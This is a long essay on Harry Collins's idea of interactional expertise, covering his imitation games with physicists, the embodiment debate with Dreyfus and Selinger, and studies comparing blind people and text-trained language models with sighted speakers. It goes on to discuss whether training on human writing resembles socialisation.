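If Madeleine could learn about chairs from conversation, perhaps other people could learn about physics or tennis in the same way. Interactional expertise is Collins's term for the ability to talk and judge like a practitioner of a field without being able to practise it. People acquire it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the practical work.

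Interactional expertise differs from knowing facts about a field. A student can memorise the rules of tennis in an afternoon but would be lost in a conversation between two players about why one of them keeps missing her second serve. After a year of such conversations, the student might be able to say whether a tired player should come to the net to shorten the points, and players might take the answer seriously, even though the student still couldn't hit a volley.

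Collins's slogan for this is "language contains practice", which he says in *Interactional Imogen* (Collins 2020) has at least three meanings. First, the way a group talks absorbs what its members have learned by doing. Nobody could have invented the language of tennis without tennis players, but it's now available to anyone they talk to. Second, this language carries enough practical understanding for a fluent speaker to make judgements as good as a practitioner's. Third, people pick up much of this understanding without anyone stating it, from how words and silences go together. A learner notices, for example, which excuses the players accept and which they greet with silence.

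Collins argues that ordinary specialists rely on the same ability. Detecting gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space, takes many kinds of practical work. The person who hangs the mirrors usually can't do the data analyst's job, and the analyst usually can't hang the mirrors, but they learn enough about each other's work by talking to fit their own work together. Someone who talks to all the specialists but does none of the work may therefore differ from each of them only in lacking that specialist's own practical skill. The argument shows that people routinely understand work they cannot do. It gives weaker support to the idea that someone could understand a field without having done any related practical work, because the mirror specialist and the data analyst probably both took laboratory classes as students.

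People do not acquire somatic skill through talk. Collins claims only that a person who cannot play the violin can understand what violinists do well enough to answer any question a violinist might ask.

### A sociologist among physicists

Collins tried the idea on himself. He had first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years going to nearly all their conferences and workshops. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, then director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the physicists enough to build detectors a hundred times as long. Barish answered him with technical arguments, although Collins could not do the calculations or help to build the apparatus.

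His test was an Imitation Game, in which a judge from a group tries to tell a real member from someone posing as one by their answers to questions. Alan Turing based his test for computers on a parlour game of this kind, in which men and women pretended to be each other. In Collins's version, described in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email, and Collins and another physicist from the field answered them. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's, and had to say which.

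*Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006), a physicist's blog post, quotes three of the questions. One was whether a spherical detector is equally sensitive to waves from all over the sky. Another was whether a heavy metal bar used as a detector goes on ringing after a burst of waves has passed, and whether the mirrors go on swinging in an interferometer, which uses laser light to compare the distances to mirrors at the ends of two long arms. (The bar does go on ringing, but the mirrors hang almost freely and do not go on swinging at the frequencies that matter.) The third was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave if the mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. The third question especially calls for some thought, because a person could read a good deal about detectors without coming across charged mirrors.

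Seven of the nine judges said they could not tell which was the real physicist, and two chose Collins. Jim Giles reported the result in *Nature* in July 2006 under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", and a news-agency story, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gave the same count. Collins objected to calling it a hoax because he thought he had shown real understanding. Alan Sokal, a physicist famous for getting a nonsensical article into a cultural-studies journal, was struck by Collins's skills in physics. But he says in the *Nature* report, which Collins quotes, that they would not be enough for more ambitious sociological research.

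The test was small, with one questioner and one real physicist for comparison. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, and a request for a calculation would have exposed Collins at once. Seven judges were undecided, perhaps because the questions didn't separate good answers from mediocre ones.

A second test in 2015 helps with the last of these doubts. Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. The gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, Collins scored 25, the astronomers and astrophysicists averaged 19, and the social scientists averaged 17. The groups were tiny, but the gap in scores was large enough to show that the questions did separate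 people, and that a general training in physics helped much less than Collins's years of conversation.

Collins also marked everyone's answers, without recognising most of his own. He gave himself 28 and the gravitational-wave physicists 23. He was sure they had got one question wrong, which asked why anyone would build a detector underground. He believed the main reason was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, when he still spent much of his time with the physicists. They had since found that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more, but by 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year and had missed the change.

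Collins minded more that he could no longer judge many of the newer members of the field. He thinks it takes years among people to learn whom they take seriously. In 1996, for example, the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked around the field, he found that nobody else had read it. Weber's standing had fallen so low that his colleagues ignored the paper, though an outsider could not have known to do so from reading it.

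### The coach

According to Collins, Dreyfus held that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. Collins thought that a coach could learn enough from talking to players, though having played might help. Collins also reports that Dreyfus thought there must be something strange about gravitational-wave physics if Collins could pass as a physicist.

Arrigo Sacchi had been only an amateur footballer, but he coached AC Milan to the European Cup in 1989 and 1990. When people complained that he had never played professionally, he said that a jockey does not need to have been a horse. His success refutes Dreyfus's claim in the strong form that Collins reports, even if Sacchi was a rare exception or would have been a better coach had he played professionally. A weaker version is harder to refute. Sacchi had kicked a ball thousands of times, so his success doesn't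 show that a person who had never run or kicked could do the same job. To show that, Collins would need a successful coach with a body more like Madeleine's.

### Selinger's objections

In *On interactional expertise* (2004), the American philosopher Evan Selinger and John Mix press this sort of objection, accusing Collins of misunderstanding embodiment. Collins took part of their charge to be that he treated the body as a sum of its parts, as if one could remove the eyes and then the hands and see how much understanding was left. Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins continue the argument in *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (2007), a four-part exchange. There Selinger says that bodies matter most when a person first learns to speak, and challenges Collins to explain how something with no body could become fluent in any language.

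This seems right about the physics test. When Collins started talking to physicists, he already spoke English and had spent decades pushing, lifting and dropping things. If somebody told him that a mirror swings on a wire, he knew what swinging was. Guo makes the same point about Collins's subjects generally. They were already competent speakers with years of bodily experience, so at most they show that someone who has a language can learn a new part of it by talking. Madeleine is a better case because she was already disabled when she learned her first language, but she could still hear, feel and taste.

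Selinger's other argument is that people can extrapolate from what their bodies have done. A woman who has never played tennis may understand a tired player's wobbly legs because she has climbed a lot of stairs. Madeleine had been hungry, cold and comforted, and could have built on that. Collins replies that somebody must say where extrapolation stops, because if any bodily experience could stand in for any other, everyone would understand every specialist's work, and a coach would have no need to play the sport. He is right that the argument needs a limit. But a person may well be able to extrapolate from climbing stairs to playing tennis, even if she can't extrapolate to neurosurgery, and the lack of an exact boundary doesn't show that extrapolation never helps.

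Collins accepted in 2007 that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, according to the summary of his exchange with Selinger and colleagues. But he said the body Selinger's argument required was still a "vestigial thing". He wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with bodies and things without, and to find out how the ability to become socialised changes as the body does less. Dreyfus then said that both Collins and Selinger had a point, but that Collins still missed the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

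Selinger also imagined a decisive test, which Guo recounts, though it would be unethical to carry out. Someone would put a newborn in a machine that blocked every sensation except the few that Collins's theory requires, and only Collins would talk to the child. If the child grew up to be a skilled conversationalist, Collins would have proved his case.

### Ribeiro and Lima

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who had written about the bread machine with Collins, later became one of his critics. He did his doctorate under Collins and Robert Evans, then spent a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley. In a 2016 paper, he and Francisco Lima argued that how well people understand a practice depends on how they have been immersed in it. Some only talk to practitioners, others also see the work and its tools, and others do the work themselves. Ribeiro and Lima said there was "not a single example" of anyone who had acquired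 interactional expertise through talk alone. They pointed out that Collins himself had been close to the physicists' apparatus for years.

Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, argue that being near the apparatus is useful but not necessary. The trainees whom Ribeiro and Lima studied found it helpful to see their future workplace, but nobody had tried giving them much longer conversations instead. Collins and Evans admit that examples of learning from talk alone are very hard to find, because anyone who wants to talk to experts has to go where the experts are. Their closest evidence comes from experiments with people who lost their sight in early childhood.

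They also ask what Collins could have learned from looking. A visitor to a large detector sees miles of concrete cover, some steel tubes, and a control room full of screens that mean nothing to most people. Collins did once learn something important beside a smaller detector in Tokyo. Many people thought its unexplained noise came from stray light bouncing off the inside of a tube. His host said this was wrong, because knocking or shaking the tube didn't affect the output. Collins later told this to Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, at a conference in Kyoto, and Sanders changed his mind. Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself or was only told about it, and he thinks it makes no difference.

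That is a good reply to the claim that Collins relied on being near the apparatus. Sanders is a weaker example, because he ran a project that built such detectors and could easily picture what a shaken tube would do to the light. The words may have been enough for him because of what he had already seen and done.

Ribeiro and Lima also describe Madeleine as a full member of society. She was a daughter and a friend, people fed and carried her, and she could thank them or complain about a bad day. Collins and Evans accept this, and they accept that she had more than a minimal body, one with only what a person needs to take part in conversation. But they ask how she understood the lives of people who did things she could not. Being cared for would not have taught her about driving or dancing, so she must have learned about them from what people told her or read to her. This is convincing about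 Madeleine, but it does not resolve Ribeiro and Lima's doubt about learning from talk alone, since people were also holding and feeding her throughout.

### Three senses of "body"

In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins changed his mind about part of this after thinking about the heptapods, the seven-limbed aliens in the film *Arrival*. He wondered whether a person who lived among such creatures could ever learn their language, and decided that a human brain might be unable to, perhaps because it could not even detect their signals. He then saw that household cats and dogs pose the same problem, since they live among people but never learn to talk. Researchers have brought up chimpanzees among people to teach them to speak or sign, with very limited success.

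If Madeleine's case showed that bodies don't matter for language, it would also follow that a dog brought up among us should become as fluent as we are. It doesn't, and Collins thinks the reason is its brain. Human brains evolved together with upright walking, hands that can grip, cooked food, a rich social life and a throat that can make many different sounds. So the body does matter to language, because it shaped the brain over the history of the species. Madeleine inherited that brain, however untypical her own body was, but a computer did not. Collins now calls his earlier agreement with Lenat "over-hasty".

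Collins therefore distinguishes three senses of the word "body". The individual body is one person's own. The species body is the typical body that a species' brain evolved with. The generalised body is any body that has senses, orientation and movement, so that it can tell up from down and front from back. Collins thinks that Dreyfus confused the first two, and that Dreyfus would have had a quicker answer to Lenat if he had appealed to the species body.

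| | Individual body that can do what most people do | Human species body and brain | Generalised body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Madeleine | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dog | No | No | Yes |
| A computer without sensors or moving parts | No | No | No |

The dog has a generalised body but can't talk, so senses and movement are not enough for language, though they might be necessary. Madeleine shows that a person can do without most of what an individual body normally does. The table includes no one with a human brain but without a generalised body, the combination that would show whether the brain is enough.

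Collins claims that if researchers could build a machine that mimicked the human brain, it could be socialised into any human society purely through enough immersion in that society's talk, and could then pass any Turing Test. It would not need to have evolved as we did, or to be able to do what the people around it did. He left open whether anyone could build such a brain without growing it in a body, and said in 2020 that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, showed a lot of promise but was "not there yet".

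The strength of this claim depends on what "mimics" means. If it means copying the human brain closely, the claim is bold but has little bearing on machines built differently. If any brain that can learn a culture from talk counts as the right kind, the claim is true by definition. A neural network trained on text falls between these cases. It is loosely modelled on brain cells but differs from a brain in most other ways, and Collins's argument doesn't show which differences matter. The dog example doesn't show this either, since a dog's brain is in many ways much more like ours than any computer is.

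### Sensors and senses

Collins still disagrees with Dreyfus's followers about the generalised body. He says its supporters have never listed what it must include, so nobody can tell at what point a body stripped of one sense after another would stop being enough. He thinks it is up to them to show that a machine needs one. An engineer could give a computer instruments that detect gravity and movement, but Collins expects some supporters to reply that sensors are not senses, or that only something alive or conscious would do. If they do, nothing a robot did could settle the matter.

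Collins and Dreyfus also disagree about what counts as understanding. Collins uses the Imitation Game as his standard, so a person understands a practice if practitioners can't tell that person's answers from a real practitioner's, however hard the questions. He doubts that anyone who hasn't given birth or been tortured could imagine it through talk alone, though he thinks they might in principle still pass. Dreyfus considered bodily engagement part of full understanding, so passing would not have been enough for him. Guo points out that many basic ideas, such as up and down, seem to come from how our bodies move, and that people also describe justice as a kind of balance. She asks whether something that had never had to keep its balance could really understand what they mean. An Imitation Game might not settle this, because the judge could only ask about balance and a fluent speaker might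 answer well.

Guo also thinks that Dreyfus tended to go from claiming that human intelligence needs a body to claiming that all intelligence does. The first claim could be true even if a machine learned to talk in some other way. Machines also make it easier to investigate what a learner can get from words alone, because Selinger's terrible experiment would harm no one if the learner were a machine with no sensations to block.

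## What do blind speakers and text-trained models show about the body?

Nobody could ethically raise a child without sensations, but many people grow up without one sense among others who have it. A colour-blind man, for example, hears people talk about red and green all his life. Language models trained only on text have no senses at all. Researchers have compared such people and these models with ordinary speakers, and the results give some idea of how much a learner can get from words alone.

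### Colour-blindness and perfect pitch

In 2004 Collins and Robert Evans began using Imitation Games to test whether people can acquire interactional expertise, the ability to talk like a practitioner, through talk alone. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), written with Rodrigo Ribeiro and Martin Hall, describes the first games. In the colour game, a judge with normal colour vision questioned two hidden players, one who also had normal colour vision and one who was colour-blind but pretended not to be. In the pitch game, the judge and one player had perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without a reference note, and the other player pretended to have it.

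The researchers expected the colour-blind players to pass because, as Collins explained in a *Scientific American* interview reposted by Anecdote's *Expertise*, colour-blind people have spent their whole lives in a community that talks about colour. By a common estimate, only about one person in ten thousand has perfect pitch, so most people have hardly ever heard those who have it discuss it. They may know what the ability is, but not how irritating it can be to sing from a score when the choir has sunk by a semitone, which a judge with perfect pitch could ask about.

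The results fitted the prediction. Judges could not distinguish players who were very familiar with a group's talk from its real members, but they could identify players who were not. Both kinds of pretender lacked an experience that the judge had. If that lack had exposed them, the colour-blind players should have failed too.

The game is still a mild test of the body's importance. Most colour-blind people confuse some reds and greens but see blue and yellow well, so they know from experience what it is like for things to differ in colour. An *American Scientist* review of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* called the experiments "rather strange" because they treated ordinary colour vision as a kind of expertise. The objection to the word "expertise" seems right, since nobody gets better at seeing red by practising. But it makes the game more relevant to Dreyfus, because the colour-blind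 players lacked a bodily capacity rather than training.

### Blind people who pass as sighted

In 2007, Collins and Evans turned to blindness, hoping to find where their "strong interactional hypothesis" failed. The hypothesis is that someone who has only talked to practitioners can in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They admit that they did not really believe the hypothesis, and they were surprised to find no limit even with blind players.

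The players had lost their sight in their early years. The judges could see, and the researchers told them to ask about things a blind person would not have met before going blind. One question was roughly how far over the line a tennis ball must land for the umpire to be sure it is out. Collins reports that the judges found it very hard to identify the blind player. Blind judges did much better at identifying sighted people who pretended to be blind. His explanation is that blind people live among sighted people's talk, but few sighted people spend much time among the blind. Wearing a blindfold for an afternoon apparently does not make up for the missing conversation.

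*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) points out some weaknesses in these games. Some people played more than one role, so they could learn from answering questions and use what they learned when judging, yet the analysis treated the results as independent. Judges also wrote their own questions, and some probably asked harder ones than others.

Arsal and colleagues instead gave everyone the same task. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they would be thinking as they crossed a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. New judges then read the descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges included blind people, sighted people who seldom met blind people, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

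To score the judges, the researchers used a measure from signal-detection theory that separates a discerning judge from a trusting one:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of genuine descriptions that a judge accepts as genuine, F is the share of pretended ones the judge wrongly accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A judge who accepts 84% of the genuine descriptions and 16% of the pretended ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2. A judge who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0, which means the judge shows no ability to tell them apart.

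Arsal and colleagues concluded that people can acquire the relevant tacit knowledge through immersion in the group that has it. Their game had a tidy format, but judges could not follow up a suspicious answer. Seven of the eight blind participants had been blind from birth, but five could detect a moving hand or had about a twentieth of normal visual sharpness. Collins and Evans already thought in 2015 that the strong hypothesis needed modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

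### What people born blind know about seeing

In 1690 John Locke described a blind man who had studied colours for a long time and said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that people born blind might learn facts about colour but could never have the idea of it. Psychologists have since tested what people born blind know about colour.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child, Kelli, in the 1980s. When Kelli was about three and was told to "look up", she raised her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. She tapped a table when told she could touch it but not look at it, and felt it all over when told she could look at it. She also held things up when somebody asked to see them. Kelli had worked out that looking is a way of exploring, and that she did it with her hands while other people used their eyes. Her case supports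 Collins, because she used the word "look" sensibly without being able to see. It also supports Evan Selinger's reply to him, because she built her understanding on what her own body could do.

Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, and her colleagues found similar understanding in adults. In a 2019 study, 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judged how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Both groups separated verbs of seeing from verbs of touching and also made finer distinctions. For example, they treated peeking as briefer than staring, and distinguished verbs such as "glow" and "sparkle" by how strong and steady the light is.

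Blind and sighted people agreed less about what particular animals look like. Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 people blind from birth, and two groups of sighted people, to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed fairly well on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these features to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions. They seemed instead to reason from the kind of animal and where it lived, and so tended to judge that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape.

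Sighted people could easily tell a blind friend that a particular animal is brown, but they rarely have a reason to. In Collins's classification this is relational knowledge, which people could state but don't think to. The blind participants' mistakes therefore seem to come less from the limits of language than from what people happened not to tell them.

A later study by Kim and colleagues separated knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. The study, described in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), compared 20 people blind from birth with 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars. They gave similar reasons and made similar guesses about invented objects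 on an imaginary island. A blind person can therefore know why stop signs should all be the same colour without being sure which colour it is.

Blind people also learn the social meaning of appearances. In *Do Blind People See Race?*, Obasogie interviewed people who had been totally blind from birth and found that they understood race visually, much as sighted people do. They could have learned this only from how others talked and behaved.

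None of these participants learned from words alone. They could touch a banana and feel its weight, and they knew what it was like to explore something and find part of it hidden. The studies are strong evidence that a person doesn't need a typical individual body to understand what others do with theirs, but they can't show what a learner with no body would understand.

### Comparing models with people

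Even very simple programs can extract some knowledge of appearance from text. In a reply to the animal study, Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan used a program that represents each word by the words that appear near it in a large body of writing. Its measures of similarity between animals partly matched the judgements of both blind and sighted people. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that text-trained networks also arrange colour words in a way that partly matches how people perceive the colours. For example, they place orange nearer to red than to blue.

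Qihui Xu and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They took about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two large surveys and asked language models from OpenAI and Google for the same ratings. In the Glasgow survey, 829 people had judged such things as how pleasant or exciting each word is and how easily it brings a picture to mind. In the Lancaster survey, 3,500 people had judged how much they experience each thing through six senses, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and through actions of the head, mouth, arms, legs and torso. "Kick", for instance, gets a high rating for the legs.

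The models' ratings matched people's best on features that have little to do with the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least well on features tied to parts of the body. An early version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that models did well even at rating how easily people can picture a thing. Text evidently contains enough clues for a model to judge that a lemon is easier to picture than a policy, but fewer clues about how much an activity involves the torso.

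The models that had also learned from images gave ratings closer to people's on features connected with vision, as one would expect if the text-only models lacked visual information. But the two groups also differ in other ways, such as size, so image training may not explain all of the difference. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* cautions that adding more sensory input may not steadily improve the match, and suggests that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. That would fit the case of Madeleine, the blind and disabled woman who became fluent in conversation.

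The Lancaster survey asked people about their own experience, and a language model has none to report, so it can only estimate what people would say. A person born blind who rated how far people experience a sunset by sight would be in a somewhat similar position. A low score may therefore mean that a model predicts people's reports poorly, rather than that it misuses the word. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) also cites better results from 2024 work by Trott, in which models approximated people's sensory and motor ratings as well as their emotional ones.

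*The Grounding Gap* covers 21 models, including leading ones from 2026, and uses a more open task called property generation, in which researchers name a concept and participants list what comes to mind. Given an abstract word such as "justice", people often mention scenes, other people and feelings as well as definitions. The study repeated two such experiments with models and found that they differed greatly and consistently from people in how they connected abstract concepts with experience. This suggests that models have trouble with more than senses and movement. A model can give "justice" a human-like score for pleasantness and still list different things from people when asked what it involves.

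The same researchers examined Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler patterns that people can try to interpret. They found patterns related to bodily sensation, inner states and social life, so the models may represent some of this information without using it much in their answers. Developers train AI assistants to give clear, informative replies, which could lead them to list definitions where a person would recall a quarrel at school. If so, style explains part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

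### Fluency without a body

Dreyfus claimed in the title of a 1967 paper that computers must have bodies to be intelligent. If intelligence includes competent use of language, language models are strong evidence against this claim. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, trained on text alone, could already hold a fluent conversation in 2022. It had neither an individual body nor a generalised one with senses, orientation and movement. Today's models can also deal with Dreyfus's example of the chair. They can work out that an upturned crate will do as a seat at a campsite but not at a wedding, and that a low beanbag is a bad choice for someone with a new hip.

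A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the models depend on human bodies indirectly. People who sit down, get tired and have bad hips wrote the text, and their experience shaped the words and the connections between them. This is probably a large part of why the models succeed. But Collins has long argued nearly the same thing against Dreyfus, that a language depends on the bodies of the community that made it and not on the body of each member. A defender who gives this answer is no longer claiming that the computer itself needs a body.

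The defender could make the weaker claim that a body makes learning much easier. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child of thirteen has heard perhaps a hundred million words. Having a body may plausibly be one reason children need so little. But this claim concerns how much text a learner needs, and a company with enough text can train a model without a body.

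Collins's argument from the species body also has a difficulty, because it made fluency depend on having a brain like ours, and a language model became fluent without one. Bedny and colleagues reported in 2011 that in people born blind, parts of the brain that normally process vision respond to spoken sentences. The human brain is evidently flexible about what it learns from and which regions do the learning, and this flexibility might matter more for fluency than the brain's particular evolutionary history.

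The defender can also answer that fluent models do not understand what they say. An Imitation Game can't exclude this, because a blind player who passes as sighted has still never seen a tennis ball land. But few people would conclude that she doesn't know what "out" means. Bedny's results also suggest that lacking an experience is not enough to show a lack of understanding, since people born blind seem to understand peeking. The defender's answer is stronger for a text-trained model than for a blind person, because Kelli could build on what she felt with her hands and the model has no such experience.

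The ratings give this answer some support. Models agree with people less about the senses than about emotions, and less still about movement, much as a defender of the body's role would predict. If text carried everything, agreement should be as high for movement as for emotions. The results of *The Grounding Gap* also support this answer for abstract words.

Another explanation is that the models lack information that people left out of their writing, much as the blind participants had not heard what colour the animals were. Writers seldom describe what their legs and torsos are doing, because their readers have bodies too. The improvement from images supports this explanation, because photographs give a model information about how things look without giving it a body.

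One could test the two explanations by giving a model long written descriptions of what each part of the body does in thousands of activities. If its ratings for movement then matched people's, even for activities the descriptions left out, the problem would be missing text. If the ratings improved only after the model also learned from a robot's movements and sense of touch, a defender of the generalised body would have much better evidence than Dreyfus had.

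The importance of the species body seems harder to test, because all the text that models learn from comes from people or from models that learned from people. To find out whether a language depends on a species with a body, researchers would need a language that had developed without such a species.

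## Does training on human writing amount to growing up in a society?

People's writing contains a good deal of their society's manners, quarrels and judgements, and a language model trains on far more of it than anyone could read. Collins accepts that this brings machines much closer to socialisation than programming did. He still thinks a model misses what people get from a family and from conversations nobody writes down.

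### How Collins changed his argument

In *Artifictional intelligence*, Collins (2018) held that, despite the success of neural networks, nobody could foresee a time when machines would be sufficiently embedded in society. He explained why in an interview about the book, also titled *Artifictional intelligence*, for BCS, the British computing society. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had described the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers, with feedback up and down the levels. Collins added a top level made up of the brains of all the people in one's social groups. People can recognise a cricket bat because they live in a society that has cricket bats. A machine modelled on a single brain would lack this top level.

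*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) reviewed the book. Collins thought a machine had to take part in society, as a sociologist does in fieldwork, and not just process data about it. Baum suspected that limited contact might be enough. About ten years earlier, he had asked specialists whether an AI that could reason about many subjects would need a robot body, a simulated body, or only text or voice. Most thought that text or voice would probably be enough. Language models soon became fluent from text alone, so Baum's guess was better, at least for fluency.

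By 2024 Collins had changed his argument, because neural networks do not depend on rules that programmers write. He says the networks undergo "something much closer to human socialisation". He now objects that they get it from the internet instead of from human groups, and that they start too late.

### Patterns that people put there

A network given a jumble of badly handwritten, unlabelled numerals may still sort them into the right ten classes, because people invented ten numerals and tried to keep them distinct. Collins calls this "implicit supervision", because the network finds an order that a culture has already put into the data. Grammar is another such order, and so is the way people word a complaint to a landlord.

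However, a pattern in the words may not match anything in the world. Collins typed a few sentences about the mountains of an invented country, Typlop Grubston, and his word processor soon offered to complete the name, as it would have for a real country.

### Family, school and profession

Collins pictures society as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, and compares it to a cauliflower, in which each floret consists of smaller florets. Nearly everyone in Britain belongs to the largest group, whose members share a language, a basic moral code and a sense of what counts as dirty. Within it are smaller groups such as plumbers, Christians and scientists. The scientists include physicists, and the physicists include the few who look for gravitational waves. Newcomers join a group at any level through socialisation. Brown-haired people are not a group in this sense, because someone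 could pass as brown-haired in a letter just by lying, without being socialised.

People join these groups in a rough order, which Collins divides into three stages. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns to speak and acquires moral concepts. Secondary socialisation happens at school, where the child learns to read and write and meets some technical ideas. Tertiary socialisation is training for a profession, with its own language and skills. According to Collins, a language model starts most of the way through the school stage, beginning with writing and missing primary socialisation in a family.

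Collins suspects, though he says he is speculating, that children learn the idea of truth from their families. A parent who hands a baby a rattle calls it a rattle every time. If the parent sometimes called it a dog and sometimes a father, the child would never learn to name anything, and perhaps would never learn that some descriptions are true and others false. Collins adds that most families in a stable society pass on the same basic values, and that families with odd values have little influence on the rest. Online, people with odd views can attract large audiences and make money, so how often a view appears there is a poor guide to its standing in society.

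Collins thinks upbringing alone is enough to explain why models go wrong, whether or not they are conscious. He imagines a conscious newborn who can miraculously read but has no family, and who gets the entire internet with no guidance on what to read. He thinks this child would form no stable picture of the world either.

The example separates upbringing from consciousness well, but Collins exaggerates how chaotic the reading would be. He says that on the internet "there is no stability, no constancy and no truth". People online disagree about elections, but they call a dog a dog about as reliably as parents do, and they hardly ever dispute that cups hold tea. Collins says that models write good English because nearly everyone they learn from does, and the same reasoning should apply to everyday facts.

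Developers also choose a model's training text. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it filtered web pages for quality and used less than half of what remained, but went through Wikipedia more than three times. This selection is crude compared with a parent's care, but it gives the model more guidance than the imaginary newborn gets. Models also do not always repeat the nonsense that is common on the internet. In 2025 Collins and Thorne asked eighteen models whether vaccines cause autism, and every answer was no. Collins and Thorne suggest that either the written consensus or the developers' corrections produced this result.

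Collins has better evidence from what models make up. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it gave a convincing answer that listed six books as his. One apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of books by other people. In 2026 he, Thorne and two colleagues published a longer list of such weaknesses, which Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises. They say that models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so, while people acquire a "classroom sensibility", which includes knowing when to admit that they are unsure.

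It is less clear that models guess because they lack a childhood. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which Collins quotes on other points, shows that after training on text, the model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched how often it was right, but further training made the match worse. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess partly because the usual tests give no marks for "I don't know". Students guess in such exams too. Poor training and testing seem to explain the guessing at least as well as the lack of a childhood does, and developers can change how they mark the tests.

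### Socialisation after the fact

After training a model on text, developers usually train it further before releasing it as an assistant. People write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and the further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Collins calls this retrospective socialisation, with the programmers acting as surrogate parents to a model already trained on a large part of the internet. For example, an early version of GPT-4 gave some general steps when asked how to make a bomb, whereas a later version refused.

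Collins describes this as a return to old-fashioned programmed AI. That seems to misdescribe the method, because the network has to extend people's judgements to cases that nobody ranked, much as a child does after being told off. His worry about who makes the judgements is more serious. He cites a *Time* report that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to a firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid workers labelled the toxic ones. Collins infers that Kenya and Western countries share some basic moral categories. But where people disagree, somebody has to choose between their judgements. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to reflect the values of "a wide swath of users", and Collins asks who decides what those values are and what would happen if somebody else bought the company.

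Parents also impose values on children without consulting the public, but there are millions of parents, and one family's eccentric ideas seldom spread far. A few companies determine the manners of assistants that hundreds of millions of people use. Collins fears that people who rely on these assistants will drift towards the values of their "hidden controllers" without noticing. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published long documents on how their models should behave, which makes the controllers less hidden, though the companies still decide what the documents contain.

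### What experts tell each other

Collins thinks scientists at the frontier work in family-like groups whose members meet face to face, trust each other and are careful about admitting strangers. Collins and Thorne argue that a model trained on text is badly placed to judge these groups' new ideas. At first, a good new idea appears in print as rarely as a bad one, so the model can't tell them apart by frequency alone. When gravitational-wave physicists explained why they would ignore a fringe paper, they relied mostly on tacit knowledge, which, according to Collins and Thorne, the physicists had built up largely in conversation.

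Collins and Thorne may put too much weight on speech. They count emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of the conversation. These are already in writing, so the main obstacle to training a model on them is getting permission.

They also make a large concession, which is that they can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to learn from their talk, as Collins did for 45 years. Like him, it would still lack the general apprenticeship in physics that comes before specialising. They say that learning from talk requires structured exposure, like a person's progress from family to school to profession. They think it would be dangerous for developers just to add huge amounts of speech to the training data, because expert groups control who joins their conversations and nobody would screen the speakers for the model. But if developers could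 structure the exposure, researchers could use models to study socialisation, including through experiments that would be unethical on people.

Collins and Thorne therefore seem to allow that a machine could be socialised. They decline to say whether current models understand anything. At worst, they say, models are "astonishingly convincing zombies", which seem to understand but do not.

Researchers have taken a small step towards bringing up a network in a family. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a young child wore on and off between the ages of six and 25 months, along with a transcript of what people said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network picked the right picture about 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. It learned names from a family's speech, as Collins would want, but the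 family was not talking to the network.

### Which of the assumptions have lapsed

Before publication, a referee complained that Collins's 2024 paper was already out of date. Collins admitted that he had not kept up with the latest technical developments, but said the referee should explain how developers had overcome the limits described in the paper. For several of those limits, this is now fairly simple to explain.

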